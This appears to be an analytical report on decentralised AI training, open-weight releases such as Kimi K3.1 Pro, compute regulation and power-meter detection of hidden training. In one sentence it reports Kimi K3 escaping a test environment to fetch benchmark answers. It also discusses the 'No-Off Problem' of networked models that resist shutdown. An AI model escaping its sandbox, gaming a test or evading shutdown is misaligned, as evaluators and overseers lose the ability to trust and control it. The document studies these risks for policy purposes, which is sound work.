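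Teutonic replaced joint training with a contest. Each competitor downloads the current best model, trains it alone by any method and submits the result. If the new version predicts a set of test passages better by a clear enough margin, it becomes the "king" that others must beat. *Teutonic-I 10B*, dendriteholdings' official description of the model, reports that the first full contest ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026 and produced 203 successive winners in 2,163 duels.

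The best of them had only 8.6 billion parameters but scored 75.3 on MMLU, against 67.1 for Covenant-72B. Real improvements in training may explain some of the difference, but competitors chose their own data, and nobody has documented whether it included the test questions. They could also have trained on the outputs of stronger models.

The next model in the series is bigger, but still far smaller than Steeves's planned trillion-parameter model. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a copy of the model's description, lists about 110 billion parameters, all set to random values that competitors have yet to train. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes an early training run of a similar-sized model on another part of Bittensor.

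### Who is responsible for a jointly trained model?

Covenant-72B was large enough for some rules on training compute to matter:

| Rule | Level in FLOP | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: approval and monitoring | 10^22 | 48 times the level |
| EU: normally a general-purpose model | 10^23 | 4.8 times the level |
| Draft treaty: cap | 10^24 | About half |
| EU: presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | About a twentieth |
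| California: frontier model | 10^26 | About a two-hundredth |

Covenant-72B generates language, so the European Commission would normally treat it as a general-purpose model. The AI Act defines the provider of such a model as a person, company, public authority or other body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free. Covenant AI designed the model, organised the training and released the model, so it fits this definition well. The open licence would exempt Covenant AI from some paperwork, but it would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

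A trillion-parameter run could raise harder questions. If the model used all its parameters for every token and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to cross every threshold in the table. A few pseudonymous programmers could publish the starting software, thousands of strangers could supply the computers, and somebody else could upload the finished weights.

Under European law, the contributors might count only as the model's developers, and the uploader only as the party that placed it on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, the coordinator of a collaboration is usually the provider, but the collaboration itself can be instead. The words "other body" in the law's definition of a provider could cover a group that never formed a company. The programmers would be the obvious coordinators if officials could identify them. If the software ran without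 them and contributors voted on changes, the Commission might have to treat the whole group as the provider, even though it would have no office to inspect and no annual turnover on which to base a fine.

California's definition more directly covers the people who start a run, because it includes anyone who initiates training. But a frontier developer must also have used, or intend to use, the qualifying amount of compute, and the programmers' lawyers could argue that the contributors used it. A contributor who supplied 1% of that compute would be far below the threshold. Even if a court held the programmers responsible, they would probably earn too little for the law's fines to apply.

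Somebody would also have to know how much compute the run had used. Covenant AI could only estimate how many tokens its contributors had processed, because they submitted updates without the details of their work. If the participants whose updates the network rejected did as much training as the rest, then participants did about 44% more training in total than the network used. In Teutonic's contest, 203 winners built on one another's models, and the organisers did not require any of them to report their compute. An official who wanted the cumulative total would have to trace every winner and trust the figures they gave.

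The draft treaty largely avoids these questions because it regulates whoever has the chips, provided that governments can find them. Even a single Covenant-72B participant would have had to register, because its eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, just above the limit of 16 for unregistered clusters. An open network could hardly get a training run approved, since strangers could join at any time from places without inspectors.

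### Can open networks catch up?

In its study of training over the internet, Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest runs on pooled computers has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used to train the leading models has recently grown fivefold a year. At the end of 2025, the leading models still used about 1,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI calculates that open networks would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but concludes that they are unlikely to do so this decade.

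The calculation is slightly off. Open networks would gain on the leaders by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 a year, so the gap would close in:

ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 5.0 years

That moves the date from mid-2031 to the end of 2030. The assumption of 20-fold growth affects the date far more. Covenant-72B used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1 and came a little over a year later, so compute grew only five- or sixfold a year. Two runs are weak evidence against a longer trend, but growth at that rate would barely narrow the gap.

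A shortage of hardware would probably stop 20-fold growth first. Epoch AI uses two large networks to gauge what is possible. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers for protein research, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. If it lost no time communicating, a network that fast could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI computing, enough for 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

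Epoch AI concludes that open runs have room to grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that the present rate of growth could last three to six years. But open runs are growing 20-fold a year, which would use up that room in 1.3 to 2.8 years. The three-to-six-year estimate fits fourfold annual growth, which is the rate at which open networks are gaining on the leaders. Even with as much equipment as Bitcoin, open networks would run out of hardware long before the five years were up. At the end of those five years, the leaders would be using about 500 times as much compute as a Bitcoin-sized network could supply.

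Epoch AI also seems to overestimate the speed of Covenant AI's network. It gives a figure of 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second, about 300 times slower than Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site. But 160 B200s could reach only 3.6 × 10^17 in 16-bit arithmetic, even with no idle time. The number of tokens per round implies about 7 × 10^16, which would make the network roughly 4,000 times slower than Fairwater.

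Kaplan's disclosure points the other way. If Anthropic can train some leading models with less than 10^26 FLOP, then open networks need about 210 times as much compute as Covenant-72B used, not 1,000. The time to close that gap depends on whether the leaders' compute keeps growing:

| Compute for a leading model | Open runs grow 20-fold a year | Open runs grow fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, growing fivefold a year | 5.0 years | Never |
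| 10^26 FLOP, growing fivefold a year | 3.9 years | Never |
| 10^26 FLOP, not growing | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |

A 210-fold increase is within the range that Epoch AI considers possible, though it would take about five times as much computing as Folding@home could supply in 100 days. At $2 per H100-hour, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, or 5% of the value of Bittensor's tokens in December 2025, so money might not be the main obstacle. But if a network paid contributors that much in new tokens, the price might collapse as contributors sold them.

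Equal compute would not produce an equal model either, because open networks lack Anthropic's unpublished methods. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training across 10,000 nodes takes six times as much compute as centralised training. If that is right, matching a centralised run of 10^26 FLOP would take 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the gap would again exceed 1,000-fold.

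## Protocol Learning: a model that no participant holds whole

Every contributor to Covenant-72B had to hold a complete copy of the model. Pluralis Research, founded by Alexander Long, instead splits the model among the participants, so someone with a single graphics card can help train a model too large to fit on it. Pluralis calls this approach Protocol Learning and hopes it will also let contributors own the model together and charge for its use.

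### Splitting the layers

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds only a few consecutive layers, known as a stage. Pluralis-8B, the company's largest training run so far, had 32 layers in seven stages. *Agora* describes how the machines handled each passage of text:

1. A coordinating machine, which needs no graphics card, sends the passage to a machine that holds the first stage.
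2. That machine runs its layers and sends back the activations, a list of numbers for each token.
3. The coordinator forwards the activations to a machine with the second stage, and so on. The last stage predicts each next token and measures the error.
4. The coordinator then goes back through the same machines in reverse order, and each one works out how to adjust its own layers.

Several machines hold copies of each stage and work on different passages. Every 20 steps they average 5% of their parameters in the background, so they average the full set every 400 steps.

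Wider models suit this method better. The machines send d numbers per token, where d is the model's width. A stage with L layers has about 12Ld² parameters, and the computation per token is proportional to that:

computation ÷ communication ∝ 12Ld² ÷ d = 12Ld

If engineers double a model's width, each machine sends twice as much data but does four times as much computation, so it has more time to send each number. *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) calls this the square-cube law. DiLoCo does not have this advantage, because its updates and its computation per token both grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

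The law concerns the volume of data, but signal delay matters too. In Pluralis-8B, bandwidth above the required minimum did not affect how much work a machine did. Machines with the longest delays did about 40% less work than those with the shortest, although they also tended to have slower cards.

### Compressing the activations

Without compression, Pluralis-8B would have been impractical. A passage of 4,096 tokens, with 5,120 numbers per token and 32 bits per number, comes to 671 megabits. Sending it would take 3.4 seconds on the slowest connection that Pluralis accepted, 200 megabits per second, while the middle stages typically needed less than 0.3 seconds to compute.

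Rounding the numbers off causes errors that build up from layer to layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by restricting what each layer can add to the model's running total. A layer can add only combinations of a few fixed directions, which every machine knows in advance. For example, if each token had two numbers and layers could add only multiples of (0.6, 0.8), a machine whose total was (3, 4) could send the single number 5, and the next machine would multiply (0.6, 0.8) by 5 to recover the total. Pluralis-8B used about 51 directions instead of 5,120, which cut the sending time to about 0.03 seconds.

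The next machine recovers the activations exactly, but the restriction still limits what the model can learn. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion adjustable parameters, while an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion. The restriction did little harm in experiments by Ramasinghe and colleagues, where models trained over 80-megabit connections learned as well as models trained over 100-gigabit ones.

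### From four regions to 330 machines

Ramasinghe and colleagues also split an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model among machines in four regions, connected over the internet. It learned as well as a version trained with data-centre connections. Volunteers took part in the next experiment, Node0. Anyone with a 16 GB graphics card could join, according to *node0*, a copy of the project's description. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists two later runs.

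| Run | Date | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 |

Pluralis-8B used about half the training compute of INTELLECT-1 and would also need approval under the draft treaty. Pluralis-13B was a short test of a system in which machines pass activations directly to one another, without the coordinators.

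Pluralis-8B learned almost as well as a comparison model that the company trained on a reliable cluster. But the comparison model used the same compression and partial averaging, so the result shows only that unreliable machines did little harm. For the same rated computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a model of similar size.

Outsiders may have supplied less than half of the computing power. Pluralis owned every machine in the first and last stages, which had 30% of the network's rated speed, and four machines in each middle stage. If its middle-stage machines were the same type as the others in those stages, the company's share was about 56%. The contributors' machines had a median of 504 GB of ordinary memory, far more than a home computer has, so many were probably rented servers.

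The whole network had a combined rated speed of about 40 H100s, and the fastest contributor's card was about half as fast as a single H100. To enforce the draft treaty's registration rule, inspectors would have to find dozens of individual graphics cards.

### Can anyone take the model?

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes giving contributors tradable credentials in proportion to the computing they supply. Anyone who wanted to use the model would need credentials, so contributors could sell access. This works only if nobody can obtain a complete copy of the model, because a rival with one could run it more cheaply in a single data centre. Long therefore requires that extracting a usable model take more compute than training one from scratch.

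Splitting the model does not by itself stop a participant from collecting all of it, because an attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until they had held every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes that neighbouring stages regularly change their parameters in ways that cancel out. Suppose the first stage multiplies its input by 3 and the second multiplies by 4, so that together they multiply by 12. They could change to 6 and 2, and later to 30 and 0.4, and the result would still be 12. An attacker who copied the 6 earlier and the 0.4 later would get 2.4 instead, so the copied stages would be useless together. The real method uses large random matrices, and the stages could change them every 30 seconds.

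When the researchers combined mismatched stages of a 1-billion-parameter model, the result predicted text about as badly as an untrained model. Repairing it took at least 60% of the compute needed to train from scratch. That would deter most thieves, but it falls short of Long's standard, since a thief could still save up to 40% of the compute. The researchers tested the method only on small models, simulated on a single machine, and the method assumes most participants are honest.

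Pluralis-8B did not demonstrate, at a larger scale, a model that no participant holds whole. Contributors could join only the middle stages, so they could not have collected the whole model. But Pluralis had machines in every stage and saved copies of their parameters, so the company held the complete model. At 16 bits per parameter, it would fit on one contributor's graphics card. Shared ownership and revenue also remain proposals. Contributors to Pluralis-8B could see a score and a ranking on a public website.

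### The No-Off Problem

If Protocol Learning worked as intended, no single party could stop a model that many people had trained together. Long calls this the No-Off Problem and considers it the approach's most serious long-term risk. A few people can stop a model in a data centre by cutting the power, but one spread across a network keeps running as long as enough machines stay online. Its owners would lose income by leaving, and that income would attract newcomers. A sufficiently persuasive model might even recruit newcomers.

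A split model needs at least one working copy of every stage, so an authority could stop it by disconnecting all the machines that held any one stage. In Pluralis-8B, that was about 15 machines for a typical middle stage. For such models, Long exaggerates in writing that all participants would have to withdraw at about the same time. The shutdown would last only if nobody had saved the missing stage's parameters. Otherwise, other machines could load them and take over.

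How hard it is to stop a model also depends on what the authority wants to stop:

- **Training.** Long suggests that outsiders could sabotage a dangerous run by joining it and submitting bad updates. This might work if the network checked only a sample of updates. If it could check them all cheaply, Long thinks the only option left might be to disrupt the communication lines. Sabotage would also leave earlier saved versions intact.
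- **Inference.** A finished model can run on far fewer machines than it took to train. Long cites Petals, a volunteer system that ran a 70-billion-parameter model at up to six tokens per second. That is slow, but fast enough for one person to use.
- **Copies.** If the method for preventing extraction works, nobody outside the network has a complete copy to recall, and stages saved at different times do not fit together. Published weights offer no such protection.

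Long and colleagues warn that their method would also prevent anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, and could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model and enforce rules on its use. That might work if the network's members want such rules, but a group that set out to offer a harmful service would have no reason to adopt them.

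For now, Pluralis can easily switch its networks off. *Agora* acknowledges that the Pluralis-8B run "was not decentralized". Every contributor had to join through one server, which issued credentials that soon expired, so the company could remove a machine by refusing to renew its credentials. The server admitted 208 of 612 applicants, counted by internet address. Only the company's own machines ran the first and last stages and did the averaging, so turning them off would have stopped the run at once.

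A government would also know whom to contact, since *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI* (Weiss, 2025) names the company and its chief executive. In a fully decentralised network there might be nobody to contact, a concern Kryś and colleagues apply to inference as well as training. Running published weights at scale usually takes large clusters, where authorities can intervene, but a fully decentralised network could remove that opportunity. Kryś and colleagues add that developers of decentralised AI recognise the problem but have no clear solution.

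### Long's case that decentralisation is safer

Long nevertheless argues that Protocol Learning would make AI safer overall than leaving its development to a few companies, partly because it could reduce competition. Companies cut corners on safety because they fear that rivals will overtake them. If a shared network could gather more computing power than any company, companies would do better to join it than to race. But Grok 4 used about 16,000 times the training compute of Pluralis-8B, so no company has reason to stop racing yet. If networks did become that large, they might race against one another. Long also accepts that participants with more computing power would have more influence, so the largest companies could end up with the largest shares.

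Long argues that the training data and code would be public, so users would not have to trust a secretive company. Publishing them would help researchers find some problems, but Long goes too far in saying that it removes the risk of hidden dangerous behaviour. Models can learn things from the data that nobody expected, and a contributor could sabotage the training. Researchers would normally look for such problems by examining the weights, but the method for preventing extraction would make that much harder.

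Shared governance is supposed to stop one person from removing a model's safeguards, because many participants would have to agree to any change. This works only if nobody can extract the model. It also leaves decisions about safeguards to people who profit from the model. Long expects them to be reluctant to shut down a profitable system, and they might be just as reluctant to vote for safeguards that reduced its income. The dispute over Bittensor's keys shows that formal voting rights may not determine who is in control.

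The case for wider access is stronger. Long gives the example of AI tutors. If most students learn from models made by a few companies, those companies can influence what a generation believes about politics or economics. Under Protocol Learning, smaller countries could contribute computers and gain some say over a model they could not afford to train alone. A single shared model could still have too much influence over what students learn, so this benefit depends on having several models to choose from.

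### Concentrated power and harmful users

The wider argument for spreading AI does not depend on Pluralis's design. A government or company with sole control of very capable AI could use it to monitor its opponents and deny them the same tools. If many groups had comparable systems that nobody could take away, they could resist more easily. Kryś and colleagues think cheap, collectively owned models could help protect people and countries from losing economic and political power. People could also train models on private data without handing it to a company. Pluralis makes a similar appeal on its website, quoting Pope Leo XIV on the people who are "merely subjected to" AI models that others train.

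The main difficulty is that harmful users would gain access too, because a network that cannot shut out dissidents also cannot shut out someone who wants help making a biological weapon. Thousands of people using the model well would not make up for one successful attack, unless they also used it to build good enough defences.

Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the leading models and society can develop those defences. But a model too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to counter the leading companies. Supporters need models capable enough to limit the power of governments and companies without helping individuals cause mass harm, and it is unclear whether such models are possible. Spreading ownership does even less to address loss of control, because having many owners does not make a system with unintended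 aims safer and makes it harder to stop.

A model with shared ownership could still have an off switch. For example, nine independent organisations in different countries could jointly control the renewal of credentials, and at least five of them would have to agree to shut the network down. No single company or government could then cut off the model's users, and a regulator would have somebody to approach. The people who most distrust central control would probably object that five organisations could still shut them out.

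## Kimi K3.1 Pro: released weights and deployment outside large data centres

A company that trains a model in its own data centres gives up control over who runs it if it publishes the weights. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open-weight model so far. Anyone can now download and run it without a Moonshot account or the credentials that Protocol Learning would require.

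Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. It uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with much more reinforcement learning.

Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement gives no figure for training compute. But a model that uses 104 billion parameters per token passes the European threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP, after training on 16 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. K3.1 Pro is therefore very probably above the threshold.

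### How far it trails closed models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common scale. K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached at the start of September. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model. It was 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights were released and 93 days on 3 December, by which time the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

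Other open models were further behind on release, with Kimi K3 trailing by 95 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, by 175. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

K3.1 Pro's ranking depends heavily on the task. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) places it 13th on Agent Arena, which ranks models using 17,500 real work sessions.

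Kimi K3.1 Pro is much weaker than rival models at some long or scientific tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) cites a test of rebuilding whole programs on which it scored 31.5, against 65.0 for a closed rival. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored 38.1 on a test of scientific computing, against 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. These scores may slightly reassure people worried about biological weapons, although neither test measures that danger.

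### The smallest cluster that can run it

An operator normally keeps all 2.8 trillion parameters in the chips' memory, even though each token uses under 4% of them, because different tokens need different parts of the model. Moonshot stores most of them in about 4 bits each. The download for Kimi K3, which has the same number of parameters, is 1.56 terabytes. If K3.1 Pro is the same size:

1,560 GB ÷ 80 GB per H100 = 19.5, so at least 20 H100s

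In practice chips usually come in servers of eight, and the model needs some spare memory for the text it is working on.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Fewest chips for the weights | In whole servers | Maximum power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 24 | 31 kW | 24 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 | 20 kW | 16 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 | 14 kW | 18 |

The middle row describes a real cluster. On Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3, a user reports running the model on 16 H200s. The weights took up about 103 GB on each chip. The cluster produced 17 tokens a second for one request and 147 a second in total for 54 simultaneous requests.

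A site at the data centre moratorium bill's 20 MW limit could power the servers for nearly 1,000 such copies. Cost would not stop a well-organised criminal group either, since 24 H100s would rent for $48 an hour at $2 per chip.

The draft treaty comes much closer to covering a single copy of K3.1 Pro. Sixteen H200s have the same computing speed as 16 H100s, so they would narrowly avoid registration on speed alone. But they have 2,256 GB of memory, well above the treaty's limit of 1,280 GB for an unregistered cluster. K3.1 Pro is also larger than Barnett's estimate of about one terabyte for the largest open models. A model of that size would have fitted within the memory limit.

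An operator could get round the memory limit by rounding the parameters to 3 bits, which would shrink the weights to about 1.05 terabytes with some loss of quality. The operator could also keep most of the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which does not count towards the treaty's limit on chips. Each token requires reading about 58 GB of parameters, so memory that supplies 500 GB a second would allow at most eight or nine tokens a second. That is too slow for a busy service but usable for one person willing to wait.

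### Serving millions of people

A popular service needs far more hardware. Suppose 100 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, including the model's written reasoning. That makes 10^12 tokens, and each takes about two operations per active parameter:

2 × (1.04 × 10^11) × 10^12 ≈ 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP a day

Chips generating text often run far below their peak speed because they wait for parameters to arrive from memory. At 10% of peak, the service would need about 24,000 H100s, whose servers would draw 32 MW. If it used copies of the 16-chip H200 cluster, at the speed the cluster's owner measured, it would need 79,000 clusters, which would draw 1.6 GW.

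This fiftyfold difference comes mostly from how many requests the operator processes together. Each time a large service fetches a set of parameters, it can use them for hundreds of people, while a small one uses them for only a few. Northflank, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3 commercially.

Large operators can therefore offer much lower prices, and most people will probably use K3.1 Pro through them. But the copies work independently, so the same 24,000 chips could be spread across hundreds of small buildings. As a result, a power limit on each site would make a mass service more expensive but would not prevent it.

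### What Moonshot can no longer control

Moonshot can ban customers from its own service and read their requests for signs of misuse, but it cannot do this with people who run their own copies of the model. Forkast notes that people can run the weights on computers with no internet connection. Moonshot cannot recall the files or force anyone to install a corrected version. People who run their own copies can also retrain the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

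British and American officials tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to TechInformed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 also escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. If a privately run copy behaved like that, only its operator could switch it off.

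The licence gives Moonshot AI a little power over large companies. Its terms for Kimi K3 let anyone use, modify and sell the model free of charge if they obey the law, but a business that sells direct access to models must first sign a separate agreement if its group's annual revenue exceeds $20 million. K3.1 Pro has its own licence, probably on similar terms. Moonshot could use these agreements to require businesses to check their customers, although a criminal with a private copy would ignore the licence.

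Governments can still regulate the companies that host the model. NVIDIA, for example, offers Kimi K3 on its servers under its terms of service, and could suspend a user who broke them. A law could require every large host to verify its customers and keep records, much like the proposals for tracking customers who train models. This would cover most ordinary use, but not people who run the model on two or three servers of their own.

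Export controls are too coarse to stop operators from running individual copies. The November rule's limit on serving Chinese companies is equivalent to about 760 H100s, enough to run about 30 copies if each occupies whole servers. TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its Ascend chips, so Chinese operators may not need American hardware. A shortage of chips would still limit how many copies an operator could run at once.

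Laws against hacking, fraud and making weapons apply whichever model a criminal uses. European law mainly regulates a model's provider and puts few duties on the people who download it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the changes take more than a third of the original training compute, and removing the model's refusals takes far less.

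### Removing hacking material before release

A developer loses so much control by publishing a model's weights that safeguards inside them matter more than they do for a closed model. Moonshot found that K3.1 Pro got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training continued. Maier explains that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release but kept ordinary coding tasks.

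Moonshot then measured the effect. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. It has three attempts at each task. Constantin gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
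| K3.1 Pro with the security material left in | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Much of the skill evidently comes from learning to program well, which a developer can hardly remove without spoiling the product. An attacker who fails on one flaw can also try another.

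Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, since few developers do. It aimed to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and on its own test K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's model. But Franzen reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, gave K3.1 Pro 64% on its index of cyber skills, ahead of the same DeepSeek model at 57% and Kimi K3 at 41%.

Someone could also teach the model what Moonshot left out. Retraining all its parameters would take about 17 terabytes of memory, or 210 H100s, at the ratio that Patel and Nishball give for GPT-4. Other methods need less memory because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added parameters. Moonshot's test does not measure how quickly an attacker could recover the lost 9.5 points this way, which is what a regulator would most need to know.

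### Accepting diffusion and building resilience

Supporters of open weights argue that capable models will spread anyway, so governments should focus on making society harder to harm. Software companies would find and fix flaws faster, hospitals and utilities would replace equipment that cannot be updated, and laboratories that make DNA to order would screen their customers. These measures also help against closed models and human attackers.

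Moonshot argues that open models let defenders examine old code that rarely gets a security review, including code that its owners would not send to an outside company. Open models also let outsiders test them without the developer's cooperation. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular describes such a test, which it ran on its own copy of the model.

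Owning a model has benefits beyond security. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. Both use much smaller and less dangerous models than K3.1 Pro, so a rule that applied only to the most capable releases would not affect them.

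A ban on open weights in one country would also have limited effect. Mozilla says that Washington debated such a ban this year and decided against it. A US ban could have kept Amazon from publishing Ergo, but not Moonshot from publishing a stronger model in China.

### Restricting releases above a level of danger

People who favour restrictions reply that publication cannot be undone, so a developer should have to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it. Evaluators would try to remove the model's refusals, train it further in a dangerous subject, and then test it. If it could guide a beginner through making a deadly virus, for example, the developer would have to offer it only through a monitored service. Barnett argues for restraining training itself, because someone can steal or leak weights that a company meant to keep.

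Moonshot follows a looser principle. Maier reports that the company considers K3.1 Pro acceptable partly because closed models that are better at hacking have been public for at least three months. This principle gives defenders some time to prepare but sets no upper limit on danger. If closed models became capable of something catastrophic, it would allow an open model with the same capability a few months later.

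The dispute is partly about whether defenders can use the months between a closed model's release and the release of an open model that matches it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder, the institute warns that defenders now have less time to prepare.

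Even four months may be enough time to secure some software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which the open model GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. The developers could close that gap by publishing each fix and sending it out at the same time. A hospital with scanners that nobody has updated for years has a much harder problem, and a longer lag would help only if the hospital used the time to replace them.

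Researchers could gather better evidence by tracking how soon after each open release criminals use the model, what it lets them do that they could not do before, and how many systems are still vulnerable by then. Delaying releases by a few months would achieve little if most victims had ignored available fixes for years, but the case for holding models back would be much stronger if attackers regularly exploited flaws before fixes were available.

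People have fewer chances to learn from small failures with biological weapons than with hacking. Protection against a new virus cannot be sent out like a software update, because vaccines take months to develop and distribute. Evaluators can test whether a model helps beginners with harmless laboratory work, but they cannot safely observe the attack they are trying to prevent. Limiting releases is therefore easier to justify for biological weapons than for hacking, even if the same model could help with both.

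## Power metering: can hidden training be detected?

Nobody can recall a published model, so a government that wants to stop a dangerous one has to learn about its training before it is published. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into two tasks: checking that known data centres are doing what their operators declare, and finding data centres and scattered collections of chips that nobody has declared. Electricity meters can help with both.

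### The rhythm of training

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) addresses the first task. In its scenario, an operator says that a facility only runs inference, and an inspector wants to know whether it is also training a model. The inspector clamps a meter onto the building's supply cable. This requires no trust in the operator's hardware or staff, and it gives the inspector no access to the model, the code or the customers' data.

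In ordinary synchronous training, all the chips compute, exchange results and begin again together. They draw more power while computing than while communicating, so with thousands of chips in unison, the whole building's power demand rises and falls, about once a second in the model that Kimpson and colleagues use. During inference, users' requests arrive at random times, so the chips are not synchronised in this way and their ups and downs partly cancel out.

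A perfectly steady beat would be easy to find, because it would show up as a sharp peak at one frequency. But real training speeds up and slows down. A single overheating chip or congested link can slow a run for hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
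2. In each frame, measure the signal at 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. For each frequency, calculate L, the logarithm of its strength relative to the frame's median.
3. Choose one frequency in each frame, so as to make this score as high as possible:

V = (sum of the chosen L values − steps moved between frequencies) ÷ number of frames

Suppose the signal is at 0.875 cycles per second for two frames and moves to the next frequency, 0.9375, in the third. The L values along this path are 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2. The move of one step carries a penalty of 1, so V is (6.0 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 1.67. If L at the old frequency has dropped to 0.3 by the third frame, staying there would give only 1.37, so the detector follows the signal. Inference can produce a strong reading in one frame, but its strong readings rarely fall at the same or nearby frequencies in successive frames.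 Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm at the score that only 1% of simulated inference traces exceeded.

### How well the detector works

The tests used 400 simulated five-minute power traces, half from a facility that was mainly training and half from one that was mainly running inference. Both facilities also ran smaller training jobs, which accounted for a tenth of the workload's peak power, so a rhythm in the power draw was not enough to tell them apart. The detector recognised at least 96% of the training traces when the operator was not trying to hide the training. A simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately.

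The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. American smart meters usually record commercial customers' electricity use every 15 minutes or every hour, so inspectors would have to install their own meters.

A 1% false-alarm rate is too high to act on. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so every honest facility would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by combining the windows. For each one they calculate p, roughly the share of inference traces that score at least as high, and convert it into a measure of evidence:

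e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

They then multiply the values of e together and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the running product by 5, one with p = 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one with p = 1 halves it. At an honest facility e averages 1, so if the windows are independent, the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days of honest operation, the test raised three false alarms.

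Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising training, and most barely worked. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the combined test still detected 87% of the disguised runs. Nearly all of the other 13% would probably have gone undetected however long the inspector watched.

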